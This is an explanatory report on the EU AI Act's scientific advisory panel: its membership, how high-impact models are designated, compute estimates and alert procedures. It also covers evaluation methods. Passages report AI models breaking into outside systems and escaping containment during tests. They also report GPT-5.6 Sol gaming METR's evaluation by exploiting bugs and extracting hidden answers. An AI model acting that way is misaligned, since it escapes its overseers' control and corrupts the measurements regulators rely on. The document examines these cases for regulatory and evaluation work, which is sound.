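# Scientific advisory panels for AI regulators: independence, expertise and the designation of high-impact models

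## What a scientific panel does for an AI regulator

A scientific advisory panel is a standing group of outside experts who advise a public authority on technical questions. Regulators of food, medicines and the environment have worked with such panels for decades. The European Union's regulator of advanced AI got one on 1 June 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 experts to it. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides for the panel. Its members advise on the most capable models and how to test them. They can formally warn the regulator about a model that worries them, but they cannot ban a model or fine the company behind it.

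### What the regulator has to find out

The company that trains an AI model has most of the useful information about it, including how much computation the training took, what its own testers found, how the model behaves with its safeguards off, and what customers use it for. An official in Brussels starts with the public product and whatever the company has published.

Events in the summer of 2026 give an idea of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, disclosed that models of theirs had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), so the Commission's first account of what the models had done came from the firms it supervises. Getting hold of a model can be slow as well. After US export control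 orders, the EU needed months to test Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to send a company a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or explanations, and to fine the company if its reply is wrong, incomplete or misleading. The Commission sent the first requests on 29 August, with questions about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

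Fines give a company a reason to answer truthfully, but officials still have to know what to ask and how to tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a company writes that it protects its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) in line with industry practice. The regulator needs someone who knows what industry practice is and whether it would stop a capable thief. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has about 125 staff, and their work also covers copyright and the rest of the Act. Outside experts can provide knowledge they lack. In the autumn of 2026, panel members helped in a small way by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

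### The terms of the Act

A general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Its provider is the company or body that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the EU AI Act, a company is a provider even if it gives its model away, for example as a free download.

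*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A "systemic risk" must also meet three narrower conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. And it must be able to spread at scale from the model to whatever people build on it. Faulty triage software in one hospital could injure patients without posing a systemic risk. A leading model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software is much more likely to pose one, since every product built on the model may have the same ability.

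"High-impact model" is short for the Act's term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Providers of these models have extra duties, and the Commission can designate a model, which means deciding that it belongs to this class. The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the best models, so the threshold rises whenever they improve. To apply the definition, a regulator has to keep up with those models, and expertise from three years ago is not enough.

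Under the Act, a reference to the AI Office counts legally as a reference to the Commission. The Office therefore differs from bodies such as the European Medicines Agency, which has its own legal personality and management board. When the panel advises the AI Office, it is advising the Commission, which also picked the panel's members.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

European food law separates risk assessment, which scientists do, from risk management, which officials do. For a pesticide, scientists at the European Food Safety Authority estimate how much residue a person can safely eat, and the Commission and the member states then set the legal limit. In setting it, they may weigh matters on which toxicologists have no special authority, such as whether inspectors can enforce the limit or how much caution the public wants. The division is similar for medicines,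 but less sharp. A committee of experts at the European Medicines Agency examines the file on a new drug and gives an opinion for or against it, which already involves weighing benefits against harms. The Commission then takes the legal decision.

The split makes it harder for officials who want a certain outcome to distort the science, because somebody else publishes it. It also leaves the decision about how much danger the public must accept with an authority that answers to a parliament and the courts, rather than with unelected experts.

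The split is never perfect. Suppose a trial with forty participants and a wide margin of error finds that a model gives beginners some help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Whether an expert reports "a serious risk" or "no clear evidence of one" depends partly on which mistake the expert would rather make, which is a value judgement whatever the expert's credentials.

The AI Act follows the same general plan as food law. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned formal warning about a model. The AI Office then evaluates the alert and decides whether to act on it or close it, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for the panel. The regulation departs from food law once the AI Office decides to act, because a panel member and two helpers then advise the Commission on the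 measures to take. The Commission may also appoint a panel member to evaluate the model on its behalf. The same group of 60 people could therefore raise a concern about a model, evaluate it and advise on the response.

If evaluation work could compromise an expert's impartiality on a panel task, the regulation requires the Commission to give that task to another member. Because experts are scarce, it also makes practical sense to use them wherever they are useful. Still, outsiders will find it harder than in food regulation to tell which judgements came from the scientists and which from the officials.

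### Tasks, members and pay

Most of the panel's tasks concern general-purpose models. Its members alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks, help develop benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and other methods for evaluating what models can do, and advise on which models belong in the high-impact class. They also help with tools and templates, and advise on the classification of "various" general-purpose models and systems, which could cover almost any question about classification.

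The panel's remaining tasks support national enforcement. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Few of these authorities can hire many specialists in advanced AI, but they can ask the panel for help, including with cross-border investigations. The panel also supports the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, through which the Commission settles disputes about a measure one country has taken against an AI system.

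A national authority must request an expert's help through the AI Office, explaining why the help is necessary and proportionate. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete request, considering the panel's capacity and whether other countries will still get their share. If it agrees, the Commission appoints experts for the job. The Office must give reasons for any refusal.

The European Commission's implementing regulation caps the panel at 60 members, who serve for two years and may serve again. They sit in a personal capacity and cannot send a colleague in their place. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight fields, which the Commission listed in its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025):

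- evaluation of what models can do and tend to do
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse, for example to make biological weapons or manipulate populations
- offensive cyber capabilities
- providers' own security
- "emergent" risks such as deceptive behaviour or loss of control
- measurement of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model

Candidates also had to be independent of AI providers, and nationals of the EU and its close partners had to fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Most of the members the European Commission chose work in academia, according to its page on the panel. The others work in organisations with links to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society.

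A small group can handle each task, since sixty members are too many to draft an opinion together. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, considering their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. If the AI Office wanted to know whether a certain test of hacking ability was sound, these three people would probably do most of the work. Day to day, the panel is closer to a pool of specialists than to a committee, though members can also start work, including alerts, on their own initiative.

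The Commission pays experts only for work as a rapporteur or contributor on tasks the AI Office has requested. Members who attend meetings, comment on drafts or vote receive no fee, but they can claim travel expenses and, if the panel's secretariat agrees, subsistence. The call for candidates nonetheless asked members to attend systematically and take part in preparatory work. On a plain reading of the regulation, members who prepare an alert on their own initiative also receive no fee, even though an unprompted warning may be the most valuable thing a panel can produce. It is less clear whether tasks for national authorities qualify for payment, since the AI Office approves those requests but does not make them. It is too early to know how much these pay rules affect what the panel works on, but people with full-time jobs elsewhere tend to put unpaid work last.

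### The panel, the Board and the Forum

The Act set up two other advisory bodies at EU level, and it is easy to mix them up with the panel.

| Body | Members | Term | Main role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 individual experts, independent of AI providers | Two years, renewable | Technical advice and alerts on general-purpose models |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Three years, renewable once | Coordination between governments on how to apply the Act |
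| Advisory Forum | 174 members from industry, academia and civil society | Two years, renewable once | Broad advice on the Act, including technical standards |

The AI Board represents national governments. One of the member states chairs it, and the AI Office provides its secretariat, according to the European Commission. The AI Office also attends the Board's meetings but has no vote, under the text of the Act in RGPD's *Article 65 Establishment and structure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board*. The Commission consults the Board on the number of experts on the scientific panel, and the AI Office has to inform the Board before acting on an alert from the panel.

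The Advisory Forum gives interested parties a hearing. According to the European Commission's page on the Forum, the Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications, and the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies and three standards bodies hold permanent seats. In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair for its commercial side and one for its non-commercial side, according to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The commercial co-chair, Catarina Nunes Santos, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI-powered analytics platform. She can hold that job while serving on the Forum, but it would almost certainly disqualify her from the scientific panel.

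A fourth body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a confusingly similar name. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and it has 40 experts from all regions. It publishes assessments for the world's governments and has no part in enforcing the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs it and is also a member of the EU panel.

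### How the panel came about

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 7 March 2025. It opened the call for candidates on 16 June with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed it on 14 September. It announced the appointments eight and a half months later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This left the panel two months to start work before the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect.

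The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission makes the formal appointments, and by November it was using those titles for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

People disagree about whether this is the right kind of panel. Some hold that nobody with ties to an AI developer should sit on it, because an expert who has taken a company's money, or hopes to, may go easy on its models without noticing. Others give priority to knowledge of the most advanced AI. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the best people in the field often have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is tolerable if enough other members have no such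 ties and the panel is impartial as a group. Still others think a regulator mainly needs its own technical staff, whoever sits on the panel. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, has called on the Commission to guarantee the AI Office such staff, along with the resources and operational independence to enforce the law quickly, as The New Indian Express reported.

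## How a model is designated as high-impact and where the panel comes in

The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model, but only the Commission can designate one as high-impact. Many high-impact models need no designation, because a model counts as high-impact automatically if its capabilities match the best available. The AI Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Designation is for models this rule does not cover, and an alert from the panel is one way to start the process.

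### Two ways into the class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classed as high-impact if it has high-impact capabilities, which the regulator assesses with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel.

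The compute figure of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs) is only a shortcut for the capability test, although press accounts often treat it as the definition of a high-impact model. A FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. A model that used less compute can still match the most advanced ones, and its provider then has the same duty to notify the Commission as a provider above the threshold. But a company just below the threshold has little reason to report that its model is this capable, and it is hard to prove from outside that the company knew.

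The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary. Better algorithms are one such development, since they let a developer get the same capabilities with less compute. There is also a dispute about whether compute is a good basis for the rule at all.

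The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, so these rules still hold. The Commission's website shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, with labels on new and amended passages, and neither article has one. The omnibus did postpone the rules on "high-risk AI systems", as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported. Those rules cover particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medical devices, and high-impact models are a separate legal category.

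### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or, if this comes earlier, of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The two weeks usually run from the point of knowledge, because companies plan large training runs months ahead. A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 3 x 10^25 FLOP knows before the run starts that it will exceed the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before a large run begins. If providers comply, the AI Office will learn of such a model before it has been trained.

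The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class, but it must show, with substantiated arguments, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer might have a case if it used its compute inefficiently and its model trails the leaders by a wide margin on every serious benchmark, but not if it merely thinks the threshold is too low.

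The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it must reject them, and the model keeps its classification. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

Some providers will not notify the Commission of a model, whether from ignorance, a different estimate of their compute or bad faith. If the Commission learns of the model anyway, for example from a published paper, a competitor or the panel, it can designate it. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models.

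### Counting the compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb that needs only two numbers:

compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to process each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and then working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

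A hypothetical model called Tern has 10^11 parameters (100 billion) and was trained on 1.2 x 10^13 tokens (12 trillion). Its estimated training compute is 6 x 10^11 x 1.2 x 10^13, or 7.2 x 10^24 FLOP. This is 72% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

The developer then trains Tern further on computer code and on long tasks with many steps. This later training takes 40% as much compute as the original run, or 2.88 x 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to about 1.01 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

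The later training counts because the threshold applies to the cumulative total. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU law, includes in that total the activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first, largest run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so Tern's developer cannot restart the count by calling the improved version Tern 2.

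The compute used to generate synthetic data is easy to overlook. If the developer had used an older model with 2 x 10^11 parameters to write 2 x 10^12 tokens of practice material for Tern, that would add 2 x 2 x 10^11 x 2 x 10^12, or 8 x 10^23 FLOP, because generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token for prediction. Tern would then start from 8 x 10^24 FLOP, and later training would reach the threshold with about 28% of the original run's compute instead of about 39%.

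The computation that Tern uses to answer its customers does not count, however much of it there is, because it is not training.

In the 40% case, Tern clears the threshold by less than 1%. The rule of thumb is not that accurate, because it leaves out some of the arithmetic in a real model, and an outsider may not know the token count to within even 10%. So an expert on the panel who gets 1.01 x 10^25 from public information has good reason to ask questions, but little basis for concluding that Tern is over the threshold. The developer can calculate the figure much more accurately from its own records of which chips ran for how long.

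Another company often does the extra training when anyone can download the model. Under the guidelines' rough test, that company becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, but that alone does not make it high-impact.

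### A model that stays below the line

Suppose the developer stops earlier, when later training has used only 20% as much compute as the original run. The total is then 8.64 x 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The Commission could still designate Tern using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Annex XIII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the official text, and the table applies each criterion to Tern.

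| Annex XIII criterion | Tern (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Number of parameters | 10^11 |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | 1.44 x 10^13 tokens, including the later training |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | 8.64 x 10^24 FLOP, about 14% below the threshold |
| (d) Types of input and output | Text and computer code |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Finds flaws in software about as well as the leading models, if it can run its own code |
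| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach | 14,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | 3 million |

Tern is a large model but not one of the largest, so the case for designation rests on its test results and its customers. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and Tern is past that mark. This presumption settles only criterion (f). To designate a model with mediocre abilities and 50,000 business users, the Commission would still have to explain why its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

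The Annex contains no weights, no minimum score and no rule on how many criteria a model must meet. The Commission must take the criteria into account and then use its judgement. It can also update them by delegated act.

The European Commission anticipated models like Tern early on. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, it accepted that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks. It can make a model far more capable without adding to its training compute. Tern's skill at finding software flaws depends on scaffolding, so an evaluator who tested Tern only as a chatbot would probably miss the risk.

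Assessing reach requires a different kind of expertise, since a count of registered accounts misses people who use a model through somebody else's product. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues studied this criterion for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). The Centre and the AI Office jointly run the panel's secretariat, so panel members should be able to get such work easily.

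### Getting off the list

A provider must wait at least six months after the Commission designates its model before asking for a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

The most natural new reason is that other models have improved, since the standard rises with them. A model that was among the most capable in March may be well behind by October, and its provider could then fairly say that it no longer matches the leaders. This argument is weaker if the original concern was the model's reach, because customers can keep using a model after it falls behind technically.

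Article 52(5) lets providers request reassessment if the Commission designated their models under the Annex XIII criteria, but not if their models entered the class through the capability condition and they failed to persuade the Commission to exclude them.

The Commission must publish a list of high-impact models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. Anyone who wants to build on a model, such as a hospital or bank, can use the list to check whether the model's provider has the extra duties.

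### How the panel issues an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 and so belongs in the high-impact class.

Tern fits the Article 51 ground. A panel member might read a public report on Tern's hacking ability, repeat some of the tests with good scaffolding, and conclude that Tern performs like models trained with several times the compute. If criminals were already using Tern to break into hospitals in five countries, the panel could rely on the concrete-risk ground instead, or on both. In either case, the panel needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, which makes sense for a group that cannot compel a company to answer.

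The two articles are slightly inconsistent. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert, but it mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. It omits alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which would seem a more obvious basis for designation. This looks like a drafting mistake. Article 51 refers to qualified alerts without this limit, and the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, so it could use the panel's evidence whichever ground the panel gave for its alert. A company's lawyers might still object that Article 52(4) does not cover alerts based on Article 51.

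An alert must contain the provider's point of contact, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It should also contain anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information it gathered itself. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders to collect evidence. The Commission must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings are poorly suited to investigating dangers that should not be publicised. To get documents that only the provider holds, the panel must go through the AI Office, and a third of its members must back the request.

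The panel then votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 when all 60 seats are filled, so if 40 members vote and 30 are in favour, the alert fails. The European Commission justified this threshold by the possible consequences of an alert for the provider. The threshold is quite high for a group with such varied expertise. A biologist who finds something alarming in her own field must persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom work on other things and are not paid for reading her evidence.

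The panel's rules of procedure may make this easier. They can provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used one for alerts, the biologist's problem would largely disappear, because colleagues too busy to respond would count as supporting her. But an alert that passed this way might carry less weight with the AI Office than one with 45 votes in favour.

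After the vote, the alert and its evidence go to the AI Office through a secure electronic interface. The panel can use the same interface to correct, change or withdraw an alert, for instance if the biologist finds an error in her tests.

### What the AI Office does with it

Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. At any point before it decides, the Office can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives.

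Suppose the panel sends its alert about Tern on 1 March. The AI Office should decide by 15 March. On 14 March it asks for the raw records of the hacking tests, and the panel needs until 4 April to put them in order. On a plain reading of the regulation, the AI Office then has another two weeks, until 18 April. The regulation does not limit the number of such requests or set any consequence if the AI Office misses the deadline. Asking for test records is reasonable, but the deadline would do little to stop a regulator that wanted to put off an awkward decision.

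The AI Office then either closes the alert or launches measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It must inform the AI Board before launching any, but the Board has no veto at this point. The possible measures get steadily heavier:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can send the provider a request for information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so, with access to the model.
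- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Designation is not among these measures, because it falls under Article 52. Under a literal reading of the regulation, the AI Office would have to close the alert if it wanted to designate Tern at once and do nothing else. This should rarely matter in practice, because the Commission would want Tern's exact parameter count, token count and compute before taking a decision that the company can challenge in court, and would get them through an Article 91 request for information. The effect on timing matters more. The two weeks cover only the AI Office's first response, and Article 52 sets no deadline for designation, so an alert in March could lead to a letter in April and a designation in November without anyone breaking the rules.

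The regulation does not expressly require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert. But the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a provider, or a national authority's request for an expert. It is odd that an alert, the most serious thing the panel can send, has less protection than these routine requests. The Commission could fix this in practice by writing back to the panel with its reasons.

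### What changes for the provider

Tern's developer already had some duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. It had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on Tern, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Designation adds four more under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text:

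- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

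The developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. Otherwise it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Article 52 contains no grace period after a designation, which could be hard on a small company that has never had a large enough security team.

Designation also ends an exemption for providers who publish a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence. These providers do not normally have to supply the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model, but they must do so once the model is in the high-impact class. A company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so an alert that arrives after an open model's release may come too late to do much good.

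Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) correctly reported. The 7% given in some press reports is the Act's ceiling for prohibited practices such as social scoring. The two limits in Article 101 are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. If Tern's developer turns over 200 million, 3% would be 6 million, so the 15 million ceiling applies, and a maximum fine would be 7.5% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion, the ceiling is 600 million.

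The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its obligations. It can also fine one that ignores a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. It cannot fine a provider merely for having a high-impact model or being the subject of an alert.

### Designations and alerts so far

A search of news coverage up to late November 2026 found no designation by the European Commission and no qualified alert from the panel. The Commission did not mention an alert in its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November, when members were still discussing the scope of their first pieces of work.

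This is weaker evidence about alerts than about designations. A designation should eventually appear on the public list of high-impact models, but an alert goes through a secure channel, and it is not clear that anyone has to publish it. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, and a warning about a dangerous model could easily fall under one of those exceptions.

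If there really have been none, that would not be surprising, because the panel is young and the best-known models from the largest developers are likely to be in the class already through the compute presumption. The Commission also did not need an alert to send its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission says its questions about the summer's incidents covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

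Those incidents have exposed uncertainty about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a problem that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October and that could also affect future alerts. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Yet Article 55 requires providers of high-impact models to deal with risks that come from development.

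If the escaped model was already on sale, the exclusion seems a poor fit. If it was unreleased, the company has a better argument that the exclusion applies, though the Commission could answer that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model is inside someone else's computers. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, the panel can be more confident of the legal basis for an alert about a released model than about an unreleased one, even though a warning might do the most good before release.

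## What the European panel has done on test methods and risk monitoring

An alert or a designation usually rests on test results, which depend on how the tester set up the test. Two competent teams can give the same model the same tasks and get results that would lead a regulator to opposite decisions. Advice on test methods is therefore one of the more useful things the panel could produce. No such advice was public by early December 2026, but the panel had started planning some. It had also helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from their tests.

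### What a tester has to decide

The tester first picks the tasks. Programming problems reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and quick puzzles reveal little about whether it could sustain a week-long hacking operation. Someone who knows the field can tell which tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out what a model can do. The tester can reword the instructions, allow more attempts or give the model longer to reason. Testing a version without the usual safeguards can also help, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless, and criminals with months to spare may try harder than an evaluator with two weeks. But effort costs money, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

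The tester also chooses the model's tools and other scaffolding, which can determine the result, as in tests of Tern's skill at finding software flaws.

Testers often compare a model's score with human performance, so they have to decide which people to include in the baseline. Beating leading specialists is very different from beating members of the public who have never seen such a task. Testers also have to decide whether to count people who gave up.

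Evaluators also have to choose how to score a model that cheats and how to report uncertainty. In one evaluation in the summer of 2026, these two choices largely determined the result.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

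Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden set of checks. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

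METR's estimate depends on how it treats these attempts. The last column of the table applies an invented rule, which is not in the AI Act, that a model is high-impact if its time horizon exceeds 40 hours, or one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under the invented 40-hour rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not high-impact |
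| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | High-impact |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | High-impact |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three legitimately, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 3 out of 10, so its time horizon is below 40 hours. If the tester leaves out the five cheating attempts, it succeeds on 3 out of 5, and its time horizon is above 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 8 out of 10, and its time horizon is longer still.

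Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because a model that steals the answer has not done the work. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, so this method can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a real skill that should worry a safety regulator, but most real jobs have no hidden answer to steal. Leaving the attempts out avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

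The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals, which matters because the AI Act's standard is relative. Transformer puts Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but at 270 hours Sol would be far ahead of both.

The confidence intervals make the 40-hour rule even harder to apply. The upper end of the interval just reaches 40 hours when cheating counts as failure. When METR leaves cheating out, the interval runs from well below 40 hours to more than five years of full-time work. A workable rule would need to set out in advance how to score cheating, and whether the estimate alone or the whole interval must meet the threshold. A panel could usefully settle this before anyone knows which company would benefit.

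METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement, but some of the evidence came from the developer, and the trend would be a poor guide to the rare model that departs from it. Better instructions might reduce cheating in future tests, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

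### Choosing the software around the model

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of benchmarks, got two very different scores for a later OpenAI model, with no dispute about cheating. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

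With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders cannot read. It also condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting with both harnesses, ARC Prize recorded 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The run with the higher headline score cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a bigger budget would not necessarily have raised the lower score.

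The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so it suits comparisons between models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator needs both kinds of result. It should test all models under the same conditions when deciding whether one matches the most advanced, but use the best harness available when measuring how much damage a model could do, because a capable attacker will also use the best one available.

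Mixing results from different harnesses leads to bad comparisons. Many reports, including an earlier one from TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Developers have their own views on which test conditions are fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for a harness that retains reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a higher score, but that does not make its argument wrong. A company trying to keep a model out of the high-impact class would have the opposite incentive and might defend the minimal harness. If the panel fixed the test conditions in advance, companies would be less able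 to choose the ones that suited them.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence that Astra learns these games efficiently, but the baseline reflects a typical successful amateur, and experienced puzzle solvers might have done better.

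ARC Prize also tried a third setup in which Astra could write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and other tools. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A regulator worried about misuse may well be right to measure that combination, but a report on the results would be wrong to say that the model alone beats people.

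### The AI Office's first requests

The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times. The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate is also on the panel, so it may sometimes be hard to tell whether advice came from the panel or from the Office's own adviser.

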